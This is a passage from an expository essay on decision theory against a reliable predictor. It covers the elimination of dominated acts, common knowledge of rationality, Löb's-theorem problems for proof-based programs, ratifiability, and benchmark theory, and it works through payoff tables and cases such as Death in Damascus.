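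Another remedy is to keep the probability of every act above zero, as Gaifman assumes. In the model of deliberation Joyce uses, a person cannot cut the probability of an inferior act straight to zero, because that would remove it from later consideration. Levi adds that probability zero need not mean impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one half is zero, but it could happen. The comparison between A and B requires only that pC have zero weight, so for this purpose the chooser does not have to regard pC as impossible.

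### Programs that reason about their own output

The excluded act causes worse trouble for a chooser that works entirely by proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, studies a program that knows its own code and its environment's code. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my output is a, the payoff is u". Once it has proved one for every possible output, it chooses the output with the highest payoff.

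Suppose the environment pays a program 5 for one output and 10 for another. The program ought to choose the second. But in formal logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So from a proof that the program will not choose the second output, it follows both that if it chooses that output it gets 0, and that if it chooses that output it gets a million.

This can lead the program to choose 5. If there were a proof that it chooses 5, there would also be a proof that it does not choose 10, and so a proof that if it chooses 10, it gets 0. If the program found that proof before the correct one, it would compare 5 with 0 and choose 5. A program with information about the order of its own search can go through this reasoning, and so can prove that *if* there is a proof that it chooses 5, it does choose 5. By Löb's theorem, whenever standard arithmetic proves that a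 statement is true if provable, it also proves the statement. So there is a proof that the program chooses 5, and the program does so.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it will not produce some output, and if it can, it produces that output immediately. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, because the program would make its conclusion false. The misleading statements about payoffs therefore never arise. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for programs of this type that have information about their search order, only a strategy of essentially this kind guarantees the best output whatever the payoffs are.

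He is not satisfied with it, because the program works by undermining its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The obvious counterpart for probabilistic reasoning is to immediately take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

A program with Nesov's rule cannot carry out paired elimination by proof, because if it proved that it would not do C, it would have to do C. A person with a payoff table has an advantage, because she can read from it what C would yield in each state, whether or not she does C. The program has to derive its table from the same axioms that determine what it will do.

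### What an eliminator may assume

Spohn and Levi hold that the chooser may reject C by comparing the rows but may not use "I will not do C" as a premise while she is still deciding whether to do C. Levi's theses do not prevent her from deleting pC once she has decided about C, because C is then no longer an option. Gaifman's allowance for past choices has the same effect. Liu and Price also accept beliefs about an act if they follow an intention formed at an earlier step. All of them can therefore accept paired elimination as a series of separate decisions, each finished before the next begins. A later defence of elimination tries to avoid any use of beliefs about an act the chooser is still deciding on.

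Rabinowicz and Hájek let her have a probability for C from the start. Hájek also cites work by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who argue that some decision problems get the right answer only if the chooser thinks she is unlikely to take a manifestly bad option. But Hájek denies that a rational person must be certain of her own rationality, so she may be entitled only to think pC improbable. That is enough in the three-act table, where A has a higher causal expected utility than B whenever the probability of pC is below one in seven, however she divides the rest between pA and pB. If B were worth 6,000,000 in pC instead of 6, the probability might have to be below about one in six million, and few people have enough evidence of their own rationality to justify a probability that low.

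Under Joyce's 2009 conditions, the chooser may also use her beliefs about what she will do. But she should act on her present comparison of the acts only if it is consistent with high confidence that she will choose the best one. In the three-act table, a preference for B fails this test if it depends on her thinking that she is likely to choose C.

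## How knowledge of one's own rationality justifies removing strongly dominated acts, from 1982

Between 1982 and 1988, several authors stated what players must believe about one another to justify repeatedly removing strongly dominated strategies, and proved that these beliefs are enough. Their proof is about groups of players, but most of it also applies to one person facing a predictor.

### Orders of belief about an opponent

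Textbooks of the time assumed that each player was rational and knew everybody's payoffs. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, objected that their arguments also required a player to believe that her opponent is rational, and presumably that he believes the same of her, but nobody had said how many levels of such beliefs were needed. Spohn treated a game as an ordinary decision problem, in which the player has probabilities for her opponent's actions and maximises expected utility. The problem becomes a game when she believes her opponent decides in the same way.

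He then counted the beliefs that each elimination needs. A person *firmly believes* something if she gives it probability 1, which is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a firm belief that the other player has a first-order belief in the same thing, and so on. In Spohn's example, Charlie and Lucy have four strategies each, and one of Charlie's is dominated from the start. First-order beliefs in each other's rationality and payoffs let Lucy rule that strategy out. The beliefs then build up as they did for Ann and Bob, and each further order removes one more strategy. Charlie has one reasonable choice left after the fourth order, and Lucy has one left after the fifth.

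Higher-order knowledge of rationality doesn't help if the first round of elimination removes nothing. Spohn gave an example of a game in which each player has three strategies, and every strategy is best given some belief about the opponent. He considered such games typical. To derive an equilibrium in this game, he had to assume that the players also know each other's probabilities, and he admitted that he had no natural explanation of how they could come to know them.

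### Rationalizable strategies

In the July 1984 issue of *Econometrica*, Bernheim (*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, 1984) and Pearce (*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, 1984) asked what we can conclude about play from the players' rationality and information. Both answered with the set of *rationalizable* strategies. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, define these for two players. A player's strategy is justifiable if it is optimal given some probabilities for her opponent's strategies. It is rationalizable if she can justify it with probabilities that fall only on strategies her opponent can justify with probabilities that fall only on justifiable strategies of hers, and so on without end.

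A rationalizable outcome need not be an equilibrium. *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Zvesper and Apt, 2010) describes a game in which two players choose left or right, and each gets 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Ann may choose left because she expects Bob to choose left, believing that he expects her to do the same. Bob may choose right for the corresponding reasons. Both then get nothing, although neither has reasoned badly. Bernheim held that rationality alone does not require anyone to play an equilibrium strategy and gives no reason to rule out any rationalizable strategy.

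This definition uses best choices, whereas elimination uses dominance. The two agree in a finite game, because a strategy is best given some probabilities for what the others do exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, strongly dominates it. Bernheim and Pearce had each player treat the others' choices as independent of one another, which can exclude strategies that survive elimination, but only in games with three or more players.

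### The common-knowledge theorem

Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, worked out how much elimination each level of knowledge justifies. Their players have probabilities for one another's strategies, for one another's probabilities, and so on without limit. A player knows something if she gives it probability 1. She has one level of knowledge of rationality if she knows that the others are rational, two levels if she also knows that they have one level, and so on. They proved that a rational player with *n* levels chooses a strategy that survives *n* + 1 rounds of strong elimination. If rationality is common knowledge, every player therefore chooses a strategy that survives all the rounds.

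The proof is by induction:

1. A rational player with no knowledge of the others' rationality still does what is best on her own probabilities. No alternative strongly dominates such a strategy, so it survives the first round.
2. Suppose that rational players with a certain number of levels choose only strategies that survive a certain number of rounds. A player with one level more regards only opponents of that kind as possible.
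3. All her probability therefore falls on strategies that survive those rounds. A strategy that is best on such probabilities survives the next round too.

The converse also holds, so common knowledge of rationality allows exactly the surviving strategies. In a finite game, elimination eventually stops, and each remaining strategy is then best given some probabilities over the opponents' remaining strategies. We can give a player the probabilities that justify her strategy, give each opponent she thinks possible the probabilities that justify his, and continue in the same way. We never assign positive probability to an eliminated strategy, so everyone in the construction is rational and believes at every level that the others are too.

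In 2007 the logician Johan van Benthem gave a different account, which *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Apt and Zvesper, 2018) extended to infinite games. He treated each round of elimination as a public announcement, a true statement after which everyone discards the states in which it was false. In Ann and Bob's first game, Ann chose Up or Down and Bob chose Left, Centre or Right. The states are the six cells of the table, and each player knows only his or her own strategy. Suppose someone announces that both players are rational, meaning that neither is playing a strategy when another would do better in every state that player considers possible. The announcement is false wherever Bob plays Right, so both players discard those cells. A second announcement is false wherever Ann plays Down, because she no longer has to allow for Right.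 A third removes Centre, and a fourth would remove nothing. Repeating the announcement is informative because whether a strategy is rational depends on what the players know at the time.

The players learn a little more from the announcements in each round, and a finite game needs only finitely many rounds, so the announcements need not give them every level of belief at the start.

### One chooser, three forecasts

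The chooser in this invented table faces a predictor who has already foreseen her act.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 8 |

B beats C in every column. Once C and pC are gone, A beats B by 2 in both remaining columns, and paired elimination leaves A. But consider someone who thinks the three forecasts equally likely. For her, B has a causal expected utility of 5, while A and C have 10/3 each, so she picks B. She has made no mistake in reading the table and she follows the causal rule correctly. The payoffs alone therefore cannot settle whether A or B is right. (An evidential decision theorist who trusts the predictor completely would take C, for 8.)

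Let *q* be the probability she gives to pC. A is better than B by 2 if the predictor foresaw A or B, and worse by 9 if it foresaw C, so

U(A) − U(B) = 2(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 2 − 11*q*.

A therefore beats B only if *q* is below 2/11, or about 18%. How she divides the remaining probability between pA and pB makes no difference.

The same calculation works for other tables. If an act gains *g* over its rival in each remaining column and loses *l* to it in the deleted one, it is better when (1 − *q*)*g* exceeds *ql*, which means that

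*q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If the gain varies from column to column, using the smallest gain always gives a safe threshold. If she has deleted several columns, *q* is their total probability and *l* is the largest loss in any of them. In the earlier three-act table, A gained at least 1 and could lose 6, so the threshold is one in seven.

So what could make *q* small? There are two ways in which the predictor could have foreseen C. It could have been right, in which case she is going to do C. A rational chooser never does C, so the probability of this is at most her doubt about her own rationality, *d*. Or it could have been wrong, and the probability of this is at most the predictor's error rate, *e*. Hence

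*q* ≤ *d* + *e*.

If she is 95% sure that she is rational and 95% sure that the forecast is correct, *q* is at most 10% and she should choose A. If she is only 90% sure of each, the bound is 20%, which is slightly above 2/11 and so does not guarantee that she should choose A. Her actual *q* might still be below 2/11, but she would need other evidence to show it. The error rate she uses must also apply to her. A predictor with an excellent record on people who decide quickly may have a poor one on people who go through several rounds of elimination.

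The chooser who gave each forecast a probability of one third has no such grounds for confidence. By the inequality, her doubts about herself and about the predictor must add up to at least a third. Someone who doubts either that much can reasonably choose B.

### What each round requires her to know

If *d* and *e* are both zero, paired elimination needs no calculation, and we can list its premises step by step:

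1. She rejects C. For this she needs only to *be* rational.
2. She deletes pC. She has to be certain that she is rational, which rules out her doing C, and certain that the forecast is accurate, which rules out the predictor's having foreseen C by mistake.
3. She rejects B. Given step 2, she again needs only to be rational.
4. She deletes pB. To be certain that she will not do B, she must, as in the first three-act table, also be certain of the certainty she relied on in step 2.

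She has settled on A by step 3, and step 4 only tells her that she can expect 6 rather than 4.

The induction for games also works here. Suppose the chooser is certain that the forecast is one of the acts that survive a given number of rounds. If she is aware of her own certainties, she is certain that she is certain of this. Because she is also certain that she is rational, she is certain that she will not do any act that another beats under all of those forecasts. Since she trusts the predictor completely, she is certain that it did not foresee any such act. She is therefore certain that the forecast is one of the acts that survive the next round. She can repeat the argument until the table has no dominated acts. The argument uses two parts of the definition of a self-aware chooser, certainty of her own rationality and certainty of what she is certain of. It does not require her to know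 which act she is choosing.

Van Benthem's announcements work here as well. Before she knows her choice, she considers three possibilities: she does A, B or C, and the predictor foresaw it. If she reminds herself that she is rational, she discards the possibility of C. Having ruled out that the predictor foresaw C, she discards B if she reminds herself again.

Unlike two players, one introspective person gets every level of belief at once. In Apt and Zvesper's models, a person would consider the same states possible in every state she considers possible. If she is rational in all of them, she is certain that she is rational. She would be equally certain in each of them, so she is also certain that she is certain, and so on.

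With two players, both can be certain that both are rational while one is not certain that the other is certain of this. Suppose there are three states. Ann and Bob are both rational in the first two, and Ann is irrational in the third. Ann can't tell the first state from the second, and Bob can't tell the second from the third. In the first state, both are certain that both are rational. But Ann thinks they may be in the second state, where Bob can't rule out that she is irrational. So she is not certain that Bob is certain that both are rational, and she could be only with a further assumption about Bob. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* discusses a similar point that Kadane and Larkey made about games.

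According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they hold that no standard of rationality determines how a player should assign probabilities to other people's choices. On this view, whether the others are rational, and whether they think she is, are empirical questions.

### Why some surviving acts are still ruled out

In a game, players with common knowledge of rationality could choose any strategy that survives elimination. This half of the theorem does not hold for a single chooser, because she knows more about herself than players know about one another. In the next table no act dominates any other, so paired elimination removes nothing.

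| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A is worth at least 3 whatever she believes, so B can be best only if she gives pC a probability of at least 75%. If she trusts the predictor completely, she must then think it at least 75% likely that she will do C. But she is certain that she is rational and certain what her own probabilities are, so she can think this only if C is also best given those probabilities. That would require her to give pB a probability of at least 75% as well, which is impossible. The same argument excludes C, which leaves A.

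In a game between two people, B and C could both be rationalizable. One player might play B because she expects C, and expect C because she thinks her opponent expects B. The single chooser can't divide these opinions between two minds. Spohn had to assume that each of his players knows the other's probabilities, but she knows both sets because both are hers. Surviving elimination is therefore necessary but not sufficient for her to choose an act.

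### Reasoning from the predictor's beliefs

In steps 2 and 4 the chooser uses the premises "I will not do C" and "I will not do B", which Spohn and Levi would not allow her to use while she is still deliberating. Players in a game don't need such premises. Tan and Werlang point out that a player's belief about his own action does not enter into his expected utility, and they set such beliefs aside for most of their paper. When Charlie rules out one of Lucy's strategies, he relies on a belief that she doesn't expect him to play his dominated one, and he needs no belief about what he will do himself.

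The chooser facing the 6-4-0 table can reason about the predictor in the same way. Suppose she is certain that the predictor believes she is rational, knows her payoffs, and foresees only acts that it thinks she might do. She can then conclude that it did not foresee C, so she gives pC no weight and rejects B without considering how likely she is to do C.

To delete pB, she must be certain that the predictor believes she gives pC no weight, and therefore believes that she thinks it takes her to be rational. If it does believe this, it expects her to reject B, so it did not predict B either.

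This approach avoids assigning probabilities to the chooser's own acts, and it can work even if she has little confidence in herself. Suppose a man often acts against his better judgment, but the predictor has long admired him and never noticed. He may think it quite likely that he will do C and still be sure that the predictor did not foresee it. *q* then depends on the chance that the predictor doubts him, rather than the chance that he is irrational or that the forecast is wrong.

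The advantage disappears if she is also certain that the predictor is infallible. C then has the same probability as pC, so she ends up with the belief about her own act that she was trying to avoid. She can avoid it only by remaining uncertain about the predictor's accuracy.

This argument has two further drawbacks. First, it requires the predictor to work by thinking about her reasons. A machine that extrapolates from her past choices, or from a brain scan, may be very accurate without having the belief about her rationality that the argument starts from. Second, she loses the advantage of introspection. She can be certain of her own beliefs without being certain what the predictor believes about them, so each further round needs a new assumption, as in a game between two people.

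### Imperfect self-knowledge

A condition is *luminous* if, whenever it holds, a person can know that it does. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that no non-trivial condition is luminous. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, apply this to what decision theory takes as given: a person's probabilities, utilities and available acts. Nobody can reliably feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People also misjudge what they want and what they can do. In one of their examples, John wrongly thinks that picking up $100 from the pavement is one of his options. When he bends down to get it, his back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital.

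Such mistakes affect some steps of paired elimination more than others. Rejecting C requires only that B is in fact available and better by her own standards. Deleting pC requires more than it first appeared to, because a rational person might do C if B were unavailable or if she did not prefer 9 to 8. The doubt *d* must therefore cover her payoffs and options as well as her rationality. Spohn made the corresponding assumption explicit for games by including the players' payoffs in what they mutually know. The assumption is easy to overlook with a single chooser, because we tend to assume that she knows her own preferences.

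She can reject B without knowing what *q* is. If she in fact gives pC a probability of 5%, A is the right choice by the causal rule, even if she is unsure that it is and could not say whether her probability was 5% or 25%. So if *d* and *e* are small enough, neither deleting pC nor rejecting B depends on luminosity.

Deleting pB does depend on it. Let *r* be the probability she gives to her own *q* being 2/11 or more. She will do something other than A only if she is irrational, in the wide sense that now includes mistakes about payoffs and options, or if her *q* is that high. The chance that the predictor foresaw something other than A is therefore at most

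*d* + *r* + *e*.

In a longer table, each further round adds another term like *r*, because she must also be confident that her probabilities were low enough for the round before. Suppose *d* is 2%, *e* is 3%, every *r* is 10%, and every threshold is 2/11, or about 18%. The forecasts she has set aside then have a total probability of at most 5% when she comes to the second act, 15% at the third and 25% at the fourth. Since 25% is above the threshold, the argument guarantees only three removals. If every *r* were 1%, it would guarantee fifteen.

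The terms *d* and *e* appear only once, however many rounds there are. If she knew her own probabilities perfectly, every *r* would be zero and the total would stay at 5%, even though she would still be slightly unsure of her rationality and of the predictor. Uncertainty about what she believes therefore limits the number of rounds, because it accumulates, while a modest doubt about her rationality does not by itself limit them.

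Isaacs and Levinstein propose a change to decision theory that would remove this limit. They imagine that Jane gives rain a probability of one half but is only 50% sure that she does. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $2 if her probability for rain is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. Ordinary expected utility theory favours the bet, but she is bound to lose it because her probability for rain is one half. Under their *self-confident* decision theory, a person should maximise expected utility using her probabilities conditional on the decision situation she is actually in. Jane should therefore refuse the bet, even if she cannot tell what her probability for rain is.

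When applied to the chooser, this rule takes her probabilities for granted, so it sets every *r* to zero if they really are below the thresholds. If *d* and *e* remain small when she conditions on her actual situation, and if she ascribes the self-confident kind of rationality to herself, every round of elimination is justified, though she may be unable to tell that it is. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a self-confident person might bet her life for a nickel that she is in the decision situation she is in, while expecting to die. They reply that people cannot always tell what ordinary decision theory recommends either, because it too depends on probabilities they may not know they have.

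That is a fair defence of self-confidence as a standard for judging acts. It is less useful to someone who wants to deliberate by paired elimination, since she could satisfy the standard without being able to follow the argument. Isaacs and Levinstein's case for the rule is also weaker where a predictor is involved. They rely partly on a theorem by I. J. Good, which implies that a person should expect to decide at least as well on probabilities conditional on the truth about her situation as on her present ones. The theorem assumes that states are independent of acts, but a reliable predictor's forecasts are not evidentially independent of what she does. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the guarantee fails in such cases. They argue instead that the conditional probabilities are more accurate, and so cannot credibly be worse to act on.

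## Acts that remain best once chosen, 1983 to 2013

Paired elimination relies on the chooser's certainty that she is rational, but it does not use the evidence her choice gives her about the forecast. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best given the evidence from choosing it.

### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey introduced the term "ratifiability" in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He had concluded from Newcomb's problem that his evidential rule sometimes picks the wrong act, and he hoped an extra test would correct it. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Sobel quotes Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the test: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

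Skyrms gave it an exact form. For any acts A and B, let

U(B given A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(B, S).

This is the causal expected utility that B would have if the chooser learned that she was going to do A. Act A is ratifiable when

U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A) for every alternative B.

The left-hand side is the same number as V(A), the evidential value of A. But the alternatives get the weights that go with A, not the weights they would have if she chose them. If the predictor is certain to be right, all the weight falls on pA, and A is ratifiable exactly when no other act pays more in the pA column. Here again is a table that took paired elimination two rounds:

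| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A is ratifiable because its payoff of 6 is the highest in pA. If she has chosen B, the predictor foresaw B, and A would have given her 4 instead of 2. If she has chosen C, the predictor foresaw C, and B would have given her 9 instead of 8. So the test eliminates B and C in one step, leaving only A.

Unlike this version, Jeffrey's own compared acts by their evidential values and distinguished the final decision to do something from actually doing it. Sobel works through Jeffrey's main example, a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners serve four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each thinks the other will probably do whatever he does himself. Confessing strongly dominates silence, but Jeffrey's original rule favours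 silence because it is a sign that the other prisoner is silent too. Jeffrey then supposed that once a prisoner is sure what he has *decided*, whether he carries it out gives him no further evidence about the other. Confessing then has the higher value whichever decision he supposes he has made, so only confessing is ratifiable.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which this result fails. In it, anything that would stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other as well. If a prisoner has decided to confess, failing to do so at the last minute would be good news, because the other would probably fail too. Silence therefore has the higher value, and it is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense while confessing is not. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, so he gave up the doctrine that the ratifiable acts are the ones worth choosing. Sobel finds the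 variant far-fetched, since the interference would have to be something like a stroke that hits both men or neither, but he agrees that one possible case is enough to refute the doctrine.

The causal formula avoids the problem because it holds the weights on the columns fixed while comparing acts, so confessing is best under any weights. From here on, "ratifiable" has this causal sense.

### Players who know their own acts

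Game theory reached the same condition independently. In this invented game, Ann and Bob can each yield or press a claim.

| | Bob yields | Bob presses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Ann presses | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks at random any cell except the one where both press, and privately tells each player his or her own part. If Ann hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so yielding is worth 3.5 to her and pressing 3. If she hears "press", she knows that Bob will yield, so pressing is worth 6 and yielding 5. The same holds for Bob. Neither gains by departing from the instructions, so the instructions form what the game theorist Robert Aumann called a *correlated equilibrium*. Ann's check applies the ratifiability formula with Bob's strategies as the states.

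In 1987 Aumann proved that players end up in a correlated equilibrium if they begin with the same probabilities, each receives some private information before choosing, each knows his own act when he chooses it, and it is common knowledge that everyone maximises expected utility. As Skyrms points out, the argument depends on ratifiability, although Aumann did not isolate the concept and was not in touch with the philosophers who had. Hyun Song Shin also wrote about ratifiability in games, as did Ellery Eells and William Harper in a 1991 paper that also discusses the principle that adding an option should not change how two others compare.

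Skyrms extracted the part of Aumann's argument that concerns a single person. Suppose that a chooser will learn something before she acts, perhaps just by thinking. She is certain that she will then maximise causal expected utility, and she knows what she would do after each thing she might learn, including how she would break ties. It follows that she is already certain to choose a ratifiable act. Several findings might lead her to A, and A would be best after each of them. If she learns only that she will do A, she learns only that one of those findings will occur. The expected utility she then assigns to each act is an average of those she would assign after each finding, so A is still best.

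In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so a chooser of this kind must be certain from the start that she will take both. She never has the mixed expectations on which the evidential and causal rules disagree.

### Why ratifiable acts survive strong elimination

When the predictor is certain to be right, paired elimination with strong dominance never removes a ratifiable act. The proof is short:

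1. Suppose that some round removes act A. Some act D then beats A in every column that is still in the table.
2. The pA column is still there, because paired elimination deletes it only along with A.
3. So D pays more than A in pA, and A is not ratifiable.

The result also holds if a mixture of acts dominates A, since at least one act in the mixture must do better than A in pA. Nash equilibria survive the elimination of strongly dominated strategies in games for a similar reason. The result can fail under weak dominance, because A may do just as well in pA as the act that weakly dominates it.

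Step 3 needs an infallible predictor, except in the first round, where D beats A in every possible state. Suppose that in the 6-4-0 table, when the chooser does B, there is a 75% chance that the predictor foresaw B and a 25% chance that it foresaw C. Given that she does B, B is worth 3.75 and A only 3. B is then ratifiable, but paired elimination would wrongly discard it in the second round. The 25% error rate is above this table's threshold of 2/11, so crossing out pC was unjustified.

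However, an act can survive elimination without being ratifiable. For example, in a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, someone must stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted where she will be and is waiting there. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz gives dying a utility of −10 and surviving a utility of 0.

| | Death foresaw Aleppo | Death foresaw Damascus |
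|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |

Neither act dominates the other, so elimination removes nothing. But neither is ratifiable, since whichever city she chooses, she would do better in the other.

The ratifiability test rejects every act that elimination rejects, and often more. One reason to use elimination anyway is that it always leaves at least one act, because the act with the highest payoff in any remaining column cannot be strongly dominated.

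Elimination also requires less self-knowledge, which matters in Death in Damascus because a self-aware chooser is impossible there. She would be certain of her act when she chose it. If she chose Aleppo, she would be certain that Death was in Aleppo and that Damascus was better, so her choice would be irrational, contradicting her certainty that she is rational. But a chooser can be certain that she is rational, and certain of her certainties, as long as she doesn't know which city she will pick. If she thinks each equally likely, both are worth −5, and either is a rational choice. Skyrms found the same in a case he calls the Mean Demon, where she loses 50 if the demon foresees one act and 100 if it foresees the other. There she can consistently know that she will maximise only if she gives the acts probabilities of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 and doesn't know how she will break the tie.

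The ratifiability test also requires P(S given A) for acts that she is certain not to do, and elimination does not.

### Changing one's mind while deliberating

Skyrms also modelled how a chooser might reach a ratifiable act gradually. Schwarz describes the process in *Back to ratificationism?*. The chooser starts with some probability for each of her acts and calculates their causal expected utilities. She then becomes slightly more confident that she will do an act that looks good. If she trusts the predictor, this changes her probabilities for the forecasts, so she recalculates. She continues until nothing changes.

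In the 6-4-0 table, someone who starts with equal probabilities first leans towards B. As she does so, pC falls. Once it is below 2/11, A becomes better than B, and she ends up at A. She reaches the same result as paired elimination without assuming that she is rational. She never eliminates C, but the reason for preferring B weakens as C becomes less probable.

In Death in Damascus the process settles at even odds, and she remains undecided. Schwarz at first found this attractive and proposed counting states of indecision among a person's options. He later objected that Skyrms's method gives indecision the average utility of the acts, −5, but if Death can foresee how her indecision will end, remaining undecided means certain death and has a utility of −10. Deciding on either city then looks better, and once she decides, the other city looks better still.

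Schwarz also asks why noticing that an act looks good should be evidence that one will do it, and how strong that evidence should be. Initial beliefs matter too, because a person who starts out very confident that she will do a poor but ratifiable act may remain so.

### Cases where ratifiability picks the wrong act

In several well-known cases, ratifiable acts look like bad choices. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, discusses two such cases from Skyrms and assumes in both that the predictor is certain to be right. In one of them, the Nice Demon, the demon rewards the chooser for acting as it foresaw.

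| | pA | pB |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are ratifiable and neither dominates the other, so elimination leaves both. Weirich thinks B is the rational choice, because the chooser can be sure of 2 by choosing it. Harper's rule was to choose whichever ratifiable act has the higher expected utility just before the decision, which means A if the chooser gives pA a probability above 2/3. Weirich objects that those probabilities are out of date as soon as she decides.

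Sobel's Popcorn Problem has the same structure but suggests the opposite verdict. A moviegoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. She also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes a subliminal message that would probably make her go for some. Her going would therefore be strong evidence that there was popcorn. Sobel says she should nevertheless stay, because she is nearly sure there is none. Both staying and going are ratifiable, and going is better in its own favourable state, so Weirich's reasoning appears to favour going. Sobel's answer fits the causal rule better, because deciding to go would be evidence of popcorn but would not cause there to be any. Elimination removes neither act, since neither is dominated.

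The Shell Game has a third act.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Only A is ratifiable, and it yields at most 1. Weirich favors C, which is certain to bring the chooser 20 if she chooses it, compared with 10 for B. Elimination again removes nothing, because each act is best in some column. A has the highest causal expected utility only if she gives pA a probability of at least 220/223, or about 98.7%, which means she must already be almost certain that she will choose A.

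If the chooser could delete column pA, both B and C would dominate A, which yields nothing in the other columns. But paired elimination lets her delete pA only after she has rejected A, so the presence of pA prevents A from being eliminated. The survival proof shows that every ratifiable act survives in the same way, however low its payoff.

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan reported a case with the same structure, which he credited to Anil Gupta. A person can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. People who smoke cigars tend to have a medical condition that makes cigarettes better for them and abstaining much worse. People who smoke cigarettes tend to have one that makes cigars better for them and abstaining much worse. Those who abstain tend to be best off abstaining. So only abstaining is ratifiable, yet it seems absurd to recommend it on that ground to someone wavering between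 cigars and cigarettes. Egan concluded that no form of ratificationism could handle such cases. If we treat the medical conditions as forecasts, each act is best in one of them, so elimination leaves all three and, as in the Shell Game, avoids the bad recommendation only because it gives no recommendation at all.

### Attempts to reach the intended verdicts

Weirich proposed that in these cases the chooser should take the unopposed act that yields the most in its own prediction state. One act *opposes* another if it yields more in the other's prediction state, unless a chain of switches leads from the first act back to the second. Each switch must be to an act that yields at least as much in the prediction state of the act she is leaving. In the Shell Game, C is better in pB and B is better in pC, so neither opposes the other. A is also unopposed, and the rule selects C, which yields the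 most, 20, in its own prediction state.

However, a chain of this kind can rescue a strongly dominated act, as in this invented table:

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B yields 1 more than A in every state. But C is better than B in pB, and A is better than C in pC, so a chain leads from B back to A, which leaves A unopposed. Weirich's rule then selects A because A yields 5 in pA, while B yields 1 in pB and C yields 1 in pC. A causal decision theorist cannot accept this choice, since B dominates A. She could avoid it by running paired elimination first, which removes A and pA and leaves only B and C to compare.

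In 2011 Johan Gustafsson answered Egan with a new version of ratificationism, which he argued gives the right recommendation in the three-option case and in Egan's other examples. Schwarz considers a different repair that explicitly shrinks the problem. His example is a choice between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs:

| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
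| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable act, although she will be tortured if she chooses it and can expect at worst a mildly unpleasant evening if she chooses either other city. Schwarz suggests testing groups of acts for ratifiability as well as single acts. "Aleppo or Damascus" is ratifiable as a group because, if she supposes that she will go to one of them, Homs is much worse than either. She should pick the best ratifiable group, rule out everything outside it, and decide again among the remaining acts. This would remove A in the Shell Game, leaving B and C, and would remove abstaining in the three-option case.

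This procedure compares payoffs in different columns, and so discards acts that paired elimination never can. It eliminates Homs because −20 in one state is worse than about −1 in another, though the chooser cannot influence which state she is in. Schwarz recognizes that a defender of taking both boxes might object that the predictor knew she was rational and released poison gas in the other two cities, so that Homs really is her best remaining choice. He leaves the question open.

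### Leaving dominated acts out of the benchmark

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, a paper published in 2013, rejects comparisons of that kind. He measures each act against a *benchmark* for the state it is in. With two acts, the benchmark is their average payoff in that state. An act's comparative value is its payoff minus the benchmark, and she should maximise

Σ P(S given A) × (u(A, S) − b(S)),

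where b(S) is the benchmark in state S.

He designed the theory for cases like Egan's Psychopath Button. A person can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. She is almost certain that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing therefore puts her 45 below the benchmark and refraining only 5 below, so on his theory she should refrain. Neither act is dominated or ratifiable, and under the causal rule she should press if she currently thinks her chance of being a psychopath is below 10%.

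With more than two acts, Wedgwood has to decide which ones to include in the average. This choice matters in the 6-4-0 table, where averaging all three acts gives benchmarks of 4 in pA, 2 in pB and 17/3 in pC. With an infallible predictor, A is then 2 above its benchmark, B is level with its own, and C is about 2.3 above. The theory would recommend C, even though B beats it in every column.

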